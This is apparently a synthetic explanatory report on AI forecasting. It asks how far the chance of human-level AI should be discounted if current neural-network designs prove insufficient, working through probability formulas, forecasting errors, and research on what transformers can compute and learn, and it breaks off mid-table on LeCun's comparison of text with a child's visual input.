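# Whether the probability of human-level AI should be discounted if intelligence requires architectures beyond current designs

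## The question and the terms it turns on

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine that performs about as well as people across intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about whether today's methods can produce one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym for human-level AI, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. Some people go further and argue that human-level AI is unlikely because the brain works differently from today's AI.

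The argument first infers from the differences between brains and machines that today's methods fall short, then infers from that shortfall that human-level AI is improbable. Either inference can fail on its own. A machine may work differently from a brain and still do the same jobs, and if today's methods do fall short, there are other ways to build the machine. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of runaway machine intelligence, lists simulating a brain neuron by neuron, evolving a population of programs through variation and selection, writing the program by hand, and machine learning. He doubts that hand-written programs will succeed but doesn't rule out the other three. How much these alternatives raise the probability of human-level AI depends on whether they would fail together, which this report discusses later.

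One passage in Chalmers's paper shows how different the two steps can be. It describes a long series of methods whose pioneers made optimistic predictions and were then disappointed. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a catalogue by a group that studies the future of AI, lists the passage among published arguments that existing methods will not reach human level. The record of failure made Chalmers more cautious, but he says the balance of considerations still favours the eventual possibility of AI.

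### Judging a machine by what it does

Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument does not depend on their being wrong. He points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. AI Impacts also judges intelligence by behaviour and leaves arguments about inner features out of its catalogue. So someone who is certain that no machine will ever be conscious can still think human-level AI very likely in this sense of the term.

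Surveys that define human-level AI by performance have used different thresholds. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They defined it as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself the advantage. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used the same term for a lower threshold, a machine that matches an ordinary person in most occupations. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI to mean AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work. Its forecasters' median date for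 HLMI was 2030.

This report's definition of human-level AI is less demanding than the Grace survey's milestone. It requires AI to match people, not outperform them, sets no limit on cost, and covers only intellectual tasks. Other things being equal, the forecast date for human-level AI should therefore be earlier than the one for the survey's milestone.

Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the year was 2116. The two achievements are nearly the same, and the researchers say they don't know what explains the 69-year gap. Quoting any such date without its question would therefore be misleading. Neither year is a current forecast, because respondents answered in autumn 2023, before much of the progress that has since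 changed the field.

### How today's systems work

A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Large networks have a great many weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model of that name has 2.8 trillion. Deep learning is the practice of building and training networks with many layers.

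Training sets the weights. The network makes a prediction, such as which word comes next in a text. An algorithm then measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the network also predicts well on text outside its training data.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of right answers. The system tries something, a reward signal scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it, for instance, to train a text predictor to work through mathematics problems.

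The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a neural network for sequences such as text. Its central component is attention, which gathers information at each position from the other positions the network can access, weighting each by its relevance.

In this report, "architecture" means the structure of an AI system and the way it learns. It does not include size, data or chips. Making a transformer ten times larger leaves its architecture the same, but switching from prediction to reinforcement learning changes part of it.

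### Three readings of "current designs"

People who say that current designs will fall short may be making quite different claims. On the narrowest reading, "current designs" means only the transformer. This reading fits a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quoted in Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Altman bets that researchers will find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an earlier kind of neural network. The new architecture could still be a form of deep learning, as both of those are, and Altman expresses no doubt about human-level AI in making the bet.

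A wider definition of current methods includes all deep learning. AI Impacts uses the widest, which covers techniques that people already know and that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". The phrase comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose "prosaic" AGI would replicate human behaviour without any such ideas about how intelligence works. AI Impacts concedes that it has not defined the boundary precisely, and some real systems fall near it.

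When developers use reinforcement learning to train a transformer to reason at length before it answers, they change how it learns but not its structure. This is a departure from the transformer only if the word "transformer" is reserved for networks that learn purely by predicting text.

External memory is a little harder to classify, because a store of documents that the model can search sits outside the network, so "a transformer" no longer describes the whole system. Sarma and colleagues still count retrieval, along with tool use and written-out reasoning, among the additions that believers in current architectures already allow for.

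In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) present teams of agents, which are models that plan and act over many steps, as a different paradigm from scaling a single model. They argue that a single network that minimises its average error over many unlike tasks has to compromise between them, whereas a router that sends each task to a specialist avoids the compromise. Their comparison assumes near-perfect routing, and much of the advantage they derive comes from giving the specialists, but not the single model, the benefit of each task's simpler structure. Even if the advantage is real, their examples include the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code, which run on existing language models, and a better arrangement of such models would be a new paradigm only on the narrowest reading.

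Kimi K3 is hard to classify because of changes within the network itself. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 93 layers in the part that handles text, of which 69 use a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention. Standard attention keeps a record of every earlier position and consults it at each step. Kimi Delta Attention layers carry forward only a fixed-size summary, as *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes for Kimi Linear, K3's smaller predecessor, and for the Qwen3.5 and 3.8 models, which use a similar mechanism. So about three quarters of K3's layers lack the component that defined the transformer in 2017. Whether K3 still counts as a transformer depends on whose definition is used. The rules of Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a play-money prediction market, allow "linear attention", the family that includes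 Kimi Delta Attention. Moonshot AI advertises the mechanism as an architectural update, while Raschka regards most of K3's changes as efficiency tweaks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a commentary on the release, describes the model as scaling "the known areas", including architecture.

A hybrid with symbolic search combines a neural network with a program that steps through explicit possibilities by rule, such as the moves in a game. Sarma and colleagues associate better integration of symbolic reasoning with the view that current approaches are insufficient. On AI Impacts's reading, such a hybrid could instead count as a current approach, because search is decades old and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had combined it with neural networks by 2016. The hybrid would count as new only if combining the two required an idea that nobody has had yet.

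A proposal by the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun raises the opposite problem. He holds that language models that produce text piece by piece cannot reach human-level intelligence, and he proposes a network that would learn abstract representations of the world from observation. This network would use deep learning, but it may also be a qualitatively new idea.

| System | Transformer alone | All deep learning | No qualitatively new idea |
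|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained to reason at length | Inside, on most uses of the word | Inside | Inside |
| Transformer with external memory | Partly outside | Inside, apart from the store | Inside |
| Team of agents | Outside, though its members are inside | Inside | Inside |
| Kimi K3 | Depends on whether linear attention counts | Inside | Inside |
| Neural network with symbolic search | Outside | Partly outside | Inside, if the joining is familiar |
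| LeCun's proposed network | Outside | Inside | Arguable |

The widest reading suits the question best, because the need for an idea that nobody has had is a more serious obstacle than a part that engineers can swap. Current designs are the methods behind the leading systems of 2026: large neural networks, mostly transformers, which developers train on large datasets and by reinforcement learning and equip with tools and memory. A new design is an architecture that needs at least one qualitatively new idea, beyond enlarging or refining current designs. Sufficiency is the hypothesis that current designs, enlarged and refined, reach human-level AI.

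If "refined" covers every future breakthrough once it has happened, the claim that refined current designs are sufficient can never turn out false. A rough safeguard is to ask whether a researcher in December 2026 could already write the method down and try it with more computing power. This test will not settle every case, and LeCun's proposal is one example.

The meaning given to "new architecture" affects both how likely one is to be necessary and how much that necessity matters. For illustration, someone might give a 40% probability that transformers alone can reach human level, 60% that known kinds of deep learning can, and 75% that known methods of any kind can. The probability cannot fall as the category widens, since each category includes the one before it. This person gives 60% to needing something other than a transformer, but only 25% to needing an idea that nobody has yet. In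 the other 35 points, transformers fail but another known method works, so most of this person's doubt about transformers is not doubt about human-level AI.

The rules of Manifold's market also separate whether AGI will arrive from what architecture it will use. Traders have put the chance that the first AGI will be a transformer at 44%, but the market is void if no AGI arrives before 2049. The price therefore reflects only which architecture traders expect if AGI comes, and a trader who is sure it will come could still bet heavily against the transformer.

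### Degrees of belief, dates and defeaters

Percentages of this kind express degrees of belief, because human-level AI will either appear or not, once, and there are no repeated trials from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who gives it a 70% chance would consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. Reasonable people can assign different probabilities. In *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art ...* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, 19 forecasters put the chance that transformers will still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 at 98%. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market on a wager between two researchers over nearly the same proposition, has stood at 64%. Under the rules of probability, estimates must be consistent. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%, and a claim can never be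 less probable than another that implies it.

Two probabilities of human-level AI need separate treatment. The dated probability is the probability that someone builds it by a stated year, and the eventual probability is the probability that anyone ever does. If *T* is the year of arrival, the dated probability for year *t* is P(*T* ≤ *t*), which approaches the eventual probability as *t* increases. The dated probability can never exceed the eventual one, but it can be far lower. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, yet he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at over one half. His formal argument concerns arrival "within centuries".

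Doubt about current designs can affect the probability of human-level AI by a given date very differently from the probability that it ever arrives. Someone might hold 60% for 2045 and 90% for eventual arrival, then learn that a new design is necessary and move to 30% and 85%. The discount, the amount by which doubt that current designs suffice lowers the probability of human-level AI, has to be worked out separately for each. Among the positions that Sarma and colleagues describe, the most sceptical about deep learning implies AGI in the 2050s or later. This greatly lowers the probability of AGI by a date in the 2030s but has little bearing on whether AGI will ever arrive.

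Expert surveys are evidence about the probability of human-level AI by a given date, but the answers vary with how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability of arrival by fixed years and others for the year when the probability would reach fixed levels. The first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. The combined forecast is even less informative about whether human-level AI will ever arrive, because the researchers fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that always approaches 100% given enough time. That curve cannot represent a respondent who thinks human-level AI may never come, so the forecast cannot show how many think so.

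Human-level AI might also fail to arrive for reasons that have nothing to do with design. Chalmers calls these reasons defeaters, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could set technology back enormously, or people could decide that the project was a bad idea and forbid the research. He qualifies his thesis with "absent defeaters" throughout, and repeats the exception in Chalmers (2012), a reply to commentators. The Grace researchers similarly told survey respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, but their question about occupations lacked that instruction. They suggest that expectations of disruption might explain part of the 69-year gap.

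For Chalmers, a defeater is something that prevents the use of a capacity that already exists. If the term covered every possible cause of failure, "human-level AI will come unless something prevents it" would be an empty claim, because the same could be said of anything. A government ban on a machine that engineers know how to build is a defeater. If they don't know how to build it, the capacity itself is missing, so a missing design counts against Chalmers's thesis. He admits that some cases are unclear, such as a shortage of resources, which might count as either a defeater or a missing capacity.

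The overall probability of human-level AI has to include both kinds of failure. If someone thinks there is a 95% chance that people will become able to build it, and a 10% chance that a defeater will stop them once they are able, they should put the chance that it will ever exist at 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. Learning that current designs are insufficient would bear directly on the 95%. It could also raise the 10%, if a longer search left more time for a war or a ban.

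## How large the discount can be

Doubt about current designs lowers the probability of human-level AI only so far as human-level AI is less likely without them. The law of total probability makes this exact. When exactly one of several cases must hold, the law gives an event's probability as its probability in each case, weighted by how likely the case is, and summed. Here there are two cases, because current designs either suffice or don't:

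P(AI) = P(S) × P(AI | S) + P(not S) × P(AI | not S)

AI means that human-level AI arrives, either by a stated year or ever, and S (sufficiency) means that current designs are enough to reach it. P(not S) is 1 − P(S). The vertical bar means "given", so P(AI | S) is the probability that human-level AI arrives if current designs suffice. It is less than 1 because a defeater, such as a war or a ban, could still stop the work. P(AI | not S), called the fallback, is the probability that human-level AI arrives even though current designs fall short, through either a new design or another route such as brain emulation.

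Someone with no doubt about current designs would hold P(AI | S). The discount is the difference between that figure and P(AI), and substituting the formula above gives:

Discount = P(not S) × [P(AI | S) − P(AI | not S)]

The discount is the probability that current designs are insufficient, multiplied by the difference between the probability of human-level AI if they are sufficient and its probability if they are not. If that difference is small, the discount is small even when current designs are very likely insufficient.

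The numbers below are illustrative. They describe a person who gives current designs a 40% chance of sufficing.

| | Ever | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of sufficiency | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability of human-level AI if current designs suffice | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Fallback | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Contribution from sufficiency | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28 |
| Contribution from the fallback | 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
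| Total probability of human-level AI | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Discount | 9 points | 33 points |

The same 60% doubt lowers the probability by 9 points in the eventual-arrival column and by 33 in the 2035 column, because the two conditional probabilities differ by 15 points in the first and 55 in the second. More than half of the eventual-arrival total comes from the case in which current designs fail. The discount isn't always larger for a specific date, though. If the date is only weeks away, both conditional probabilities are close to zero, so the discount is too.

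### Which input matters most

For eventual arrival, raising P(S) by one point raises P(AI) by 0.15 points, while raising the fallback by one point raises it by 0.6 points, four times as much. For 2035, the two effects are about equal, at 0.55 and 0.6 points. But people's estimates of P(S) span most of the scale, whereas the fallback for 2035 has less room to vary, unless a new design could come quickly, because the date is nine years away.

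The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Total, ever | Discount | Total, by 2035 | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 9 points | 37% | 33 points |
| P(S) falls to 0.2 | 83% | 12 points | 26% | 44 points |
| P(S) rises to 0.8 | 92% | 3 points | 59% | 11 points |
| Fallback falls to 0.50 (ever) or 0.05 (by 2035) | 68% | 27 points | 31% | 39 points |
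| Fallback rises to 0.95 (ever) or 0.30 (by 2035) | 95% | 0 points | 46% | 24 points |
| P(AI given S) falls to 0.85 (ever) or 0.50 (by 2035) | 82% | 3 points | 29% | 21 points |

Two people who put sufficiency at 20% and 80% disagree strongly about today's AI, but if they share the other inputs, their probabilities of human-level AI differ by only 9 points eventually and by 33 points for 2035. With the other inputs as in the example, the eventual probability falls below 50% only if the eventual fallback is below 0.20. Even for someone certain that current designs will fail, the fallback would have to be below 0.50.

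The fallback is also the hardest input to estimate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, says that paradigm shifts are much harder to predict than refinements of current methods, and that they are likely to come in response to a ceiling on the current approach. If that is right, forecasters cannot estimate the fallback from current research, because much of the work that would determine it may not begin until current designs stall.

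### Three errors

Treating "not by this route" as "never" sets the fallback to zero, which in the example lowers the eventual probability from 0.86 to 0.38 and raises the discount from 9 points to 57. A list of requirements can make this mistake hard to notice. Someone might argue that human-level AI requires that larger models keep performing better, that training data not run out, and that models learn from experience, then give each a 70% chance and multiply them to get about 34%. At best that is an estimate of P(S), because these are requirements for current designs. A brain emulation, for example, does not need a large stock of training text.

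In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named a broader version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Yudkowsky's main criticism was that people estimate the probability of a later stage without imagining how much they would have learned from success at the earlier ones. He added that people avoid probabilities near 100%, so a long enough list makes anything look improbable, and that they often neglect other ways of reaching a stage. He thought this neglect of alternatives mattered little in Silver's forecast, but it is the part of his criticism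 that applies most directly to human-level AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can be valid. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones, and had left out alternative paths because one path seemed far likelier than the rest. A sceptic about human-level AI could make the same defence, but would then need a separate argument that human-level AI is unlikely if current designs fall short. Doubt about current designs is not enough to show that.

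Another error is discounting twice. In the example, a forecaster who gives 37% for 2035 has already allowed for a 60% chance that current designs fall short. A reader who mistakes the 37% for P(AI | S) and applies the formula again gets 0.4 × 0.37 + 0.6 × 0.15, or about 24%. This mistake is easy to make with expert surveys. Grace and colleagues did not ask their respondents to assume that current designs suffice, so the combined forecast already includes the views of both people who expect them to suffice and people who don't. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolations of past trends assume continuity and cannot predict a plateau, so the dates they produce are closer to P(AI | S) and still need the discount.

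AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives both a model's output and forecasters' own adjusted estimates. The model forecasts milestones such as the full automation of coding, mainly by extrapolating the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. With forecaster Eli Lifland's preferred settings, its median date was late 2030. Lifland's own median was mid 2032, later mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it left out. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions, which left a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. These dates are a year old, but they still show how a discount could be counted twice. A reader has good reason to discount the late-2030 date for what the model omits, but the mid-2032 date already includes that discount.

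Doubting that current designs suffice lowers the probability less than learning that they don't, though people also confuse the two. The person in the example has doubts and holds 86% for eventual arrival and 37% for 2035. If they learned for certain that current designs fall short, they would move to the fallbacks of 80% and 15%, a further drop of 6 and 22 points. The discount and this further drop add up to the whole gap (9 + 6 = 15, and 33 + 22 = 55), so the more someone already doubts current designs, the less their estimate falls if the doubt proves right.

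Most evidence would not settle whether current designs are sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the standard rule for learning from evidence: a person who learns E and nothing more should change their probability for X to P(X | E), the probability of X and E together divided by the probability of E. Suppose that leading models fail a test, and that such a failure is twice as likely if current designs are insufficient. The odds on sufficiency then go from 0.4 : 0.6 to 0.4 : 1.2, so P(S) falls to 0.25. If the failure affects the probability of human-level AI only as evidence about sufficiency, the eventual probability becomes 84% and the probability for 2035 becomes 29%. They would fall to 80% and 15% only if the failure proved that current designs are insufficient.

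### Allowing for a flawed argument

The fallback of 0.80 has to rest on an argument that other routes would probably work, and that argument may be unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this in assessments of rare catastrophes, such as the feared destruction of the Earth by a particle collider. An analysis gives the probability of an event X only on the assumption A that its own argument is sound. The probability that a reader should hold is:

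P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's probability should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

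Ord and colleagues sort flaws in arguments into inadequate theories, inadequate models and mistakes in calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on an inadequate theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. An argument that other routes could lead to human-level AI could fail in a similar way if intelligence depends on something not yet discovered. AI forecasts have also had more ordinary flaws. AI Futures Project found that its previous model left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. Correcting these flaws and taking a more cautious view of how much early AI speeds up research moved one forecast date later by about two years.

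To apply the method here, suppose, also for illustration, that the case for other routes has a 70% chance of being sound, and that the fallback is 0.80 if it is sound and 0.40 if it isn't. The mixed fallback is then 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68. This lowers the eventual probability of human-level AI from 86% to about 79%, and increases the discount from 9 points to 16. The 0.40 is above zero because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Using zero would repeat the mistake of treating "not for this reason" as "not at all", and would lower the eventual probability to 72%. If the original 0.80 already allowed for mistakes in the argument, this correction would count those mistakes twice.

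A small chance of a flaw in the argument hardly changes a moderate probability. In an example from Ord and colleagues, 10% becomes 10.001%. The correction matters most for extreme estimates, including very high ones. If the case for other routes yielded a fallback estimate of 0.99, the same mixture would lower it to 0.81, raising the chance of failure from 1% to about 19%. Almost all of that 19% would come from the possible flaw, so raising the fallback estimate from 0.99 to 0.999 would make very little difference.

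A second, independent argument would help more. If each argument has a 30% chance of being unsound, and either alone would support 0.80, the chance that both fail is only 9%. The mixed fallback then rises back to about 0.76 and the eventual probability to 84%. The second argument adds much less if it relies on the same premise as the first, because both can then fail together.

The same method applies to arguments that current designs can never suffice. Ord and colleagues point out that an argument that an event is impossible shows only that P(X | A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound, is zero. Someone who is 80% confident in such an argument, and who would give current designs a 50% chance of sufficing if it were flawed, should put P(S), the probability that current designs suffice, at 10%. Their probability of human-level AI by 2035 would then be about 20%, compared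 with 15% if they were certain of the argument.

### Whether the inputs are too vague

None of these inputs comes from measurement, and some people think nobody should calculate with them. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that not every argument has a probability that can be given a number (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). The encyclopedia's main article raises a related puzzle about a forecast of global warming: if 0.75 seems a reasonable degree of belief, why not 0.75001?

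The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability from the record of similar past events or from a trusted theory, and that AI-caused extinction has neither. That leaves only judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. This is a fair point against the 70% in the example above, which is a judgement about an argument rather than its output.

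For very small probabilities, they calculate that it could take a hundred million forecasts to tell an accurate forecaster from one who overestimates rare events. The probabilities at issue here are mostly in the middle of the scale, where errors show up much sooner if there are outcomes to check. They also object to using such numbers to justify government restrictions, not to forecasting in general, and they consider forecasts of AI milestones more feasible. But forecasters have a poor record on human-level AI itself. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

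If the inputs are too vague to support 86%, and so a small discount, they are also too vague to support a large one. Someone who says that human-level AI is unlikely because it needs a new design is also judging how likely people are to find that design, even if they never put a number on it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, also offers a practical reply. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. This explains why people need rough numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers more reliable.

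A more useful response is to calculate with ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to represent vague belief as a committee whose members each hold one precise set of probabilities. A conclusion is stable if every member accepts it. Suppose the members' values for P(S) run from 0.2 to 0.7, for eventual arrival if current designs suffice from 0.90 to 0.98, and for eventual arrival if they don't from 0.50 to 0.90. The most pessimistic combination gives 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.58, and the most optimistic gives about 0.96, so every member agrees that human-level AI will probably arrive eventually.

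Suppose the probability of human-level AI by 2035 is between 40% and 90% if current designs suffice, and between 5% and 30% if they don't. The overall probability is then between 12% and 72%, so the committee cannot agree on whether human-level AI by 2035 is more likely than not. It also disagrees about the size of the discount, which ranges from 0 to 38 percentage points for eventual arrival and from 3 to 68 points for arrival by 2035.

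Giving each input its own range can hide links between them. For example, someone who doubts current designs because they think no computer could be intelligent should also have a low fallback. The 58% figure already allows for this, since it combines the lowest P(S) with the lowest fallback, but it depends on the fallback being at least 0.50. With the other two inputs at their most pessimistic, human-level AI remains more likely than not as long as the fallback is above 0.40. Someone who cannot choose between 0.55 and 0.85 may still be able to say whether the fallback is above 0.40.

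## Whether current designs fall short

The probability that current designs suffice, P(S) in the formula above, depends on what might be wrong with them. Sceptics make at least four different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

The claim that current designs fall short could mean that no setting of a network's weights would make it carry out the computation that human-level intelligence needs. It could also mean that suitable weights exist but training doesn't find them, or that training would find them only with more data, computing power or money than developers will ever have. Finally, it could mean that current systems lack a component, such as a way to keep learning on the job, that more training of the same kind would not supply.

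If a network cannot represent a computation, someone has to change its structure. If it can represent the computation but fails to learn it, different examples may be enough. High costs may delay human-level AI without requiring a new idea, because they can fall as chips and methods improve. A missing component could require a new idea or just a good deal of engineering. Sarma and colleagues find the same split among people who think deep learning is sound but insufficient. Some expect targeted improvements to close the gap, and others expect a more radical departure.

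### What transformers can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it passes its input through them once to produce each token (a word or part of a word), however long the input is. This works well for problems that can be solved in parallel, but badly for problems where each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose someone repeatedly swaps five cups in a row. A person can find the final order by following the swaps one by one, but theorists expect that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find it in one pass for every length of list.

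Researchers make the limits of transformers precise by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. Earlier proofs showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on these proofs to work out what changes if the transformer writes intermediate tokens before it answers, a practice called chain of thought. Each token goes back in as input, so the text can serve as a running record of the computation.

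| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether most digits in a string are 1s |
| In proportion to log *n* | At most, problems that need very little memory | No known problem where these tokens help |
| In proportion to *n* | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do | The order of the shuffled cups |
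| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Whether a set of linear equations has a solution |

In the proof behind the last two rows, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It carries out one step of the machine for each token it writes, using attention to look up what it last wrote in the relevant place. So *t* tokens are enough for at least *t* steps of computation. An ordinary computer can reproduce the result in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, which limits how much the tokens can add. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion through a separate proof that uses circuits instead of Turing machines.

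These results remove the simplest reason to think transformers cannot represent what intelligence needs. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note that most modern language models already use written reasoning of this kind, so the limit on answering at once does not apply to them. If a computer could efficiently simulate whatever the brain does when it thinks, some transformer with enough tokens could do so too.

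The proofs idealise the network. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text, simplify attention, and slightly generalise one standard operation. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that small choices like these can change the results significantly. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, while real models have a large but fixed maximum number of tokens. A limit that appears only as inputs grow without bound might therefore never matter in practice, and an ability might require too many tokens to be usable.

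Even without these idealisations, the other three claims would remain open. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would probably take too much computation to be practical. Their theorem is about solving one problem from one input, so it has no bearing on whether a system can get better at its job over a year.

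### What training finds

The gap between representing a solution and learning it appears in parity, the very simple problem of deciding whether a string of digits contains an even number of 1s. Parity lies inside TC⁰, so the limit on answering at once does not rule it out. But when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers to solve it without written reasoning, the networks failed to fit even their training examples. The researchers think this points to an obstacle in the training process.

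They compared the predictions of seven theories of transformers with experiments on a range of such tasks. The theories were usually right when they predicted that a task would be hard, but much less reliable when they predicted that it would be easy. In those cases, a theorist had often worked out suitable weights by hand, and nothing guaranteed that training would find them.

Some predictions of failure were also wrong. Several theories assume that each attention unit attends to exactly one position. This would make it impossible to count across a whole string, so the theories imply that transformers cannot learn to tell whether most digits are 1s. The trained networks learned to do this, and answered correctly even on strings longer than any in training. Large pretrained language models also behaved differently from small networks trained from scratch. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that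 a theory of language models must account for data and training as well as architecture, which is a reason not to put much weight on any argument from architecture alone.

Written reasoning alone does not remove the difficulty. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied which problems a transformer can learn from worked solutions of limited length and then solve at greater lengths. Assuming an idealised model of learning, a fixed vocabulary and the standard ways of marking position, they found that this extension is guaranteed only for problems within TC⁰. The extra power that Merrill and Sabharwal proved still exists, but a transformer trained only on short examples may not acquire it. The main obstacles are copying arbitrary strings and finding the most recent value written in a given place.

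The same researchers found a way round both. They gave each memory location its own marker token, so that the vocabulary grows with the problem, and had the network record changes in value instead of the values. The network can then recover the current value by counting changes. Under the same kind of idealisation, a transformer using this notation can learn to imitate any Turing machine and extend what it learned to longer runs. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch on parity, logical formulas and reshuffled objects did not extend ordinary written reasoning to longer problems, but the new notation helped. It also improved the answers of existing models with up to 70 billion weights. Better notation overcame a proven limit on learning in this case. It counts as a refinement of current designs because engineers could try it immediately.

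Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that ordinary neural networks do not reliably learn abstract rules, meaning rules that hold for every value of a variable. In one of his examples, a network learned to copy binary numbers, but every number in its training was even and so ended in 0. When it received an odd number, it copied the other digits and put a 0 at the end. A person shown the same examples would probably guess that the output is always the same as the input. Marcus concludes that intelligence needs explicit machinery for symbols and variables.

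Altabaa and colleagues' results give Marcus partial support. Their transformers learned some rules well enough to apply them to longer strings and failed to learn others, so the weakness is real but depends on the task. Current designs also include tools. A model that can write and run a short program can use variables, and such a program can compute the parity of a string of any length. Marcus could rightly reply that the symbolic program is then solving the problem, but building a language model that runs programs requires no new ideas as of 2026.

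### Text, sight and the cost of learning

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models compares their training text with what a small child sees. He gave one version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports another. Both versions assume that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes.

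| | Version of March 2024 | Version reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 TB |
| Flow through the optic nerve | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| What the child has seen | about 1,150 TB | about 115 TB |
| Sight divided by text | about 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

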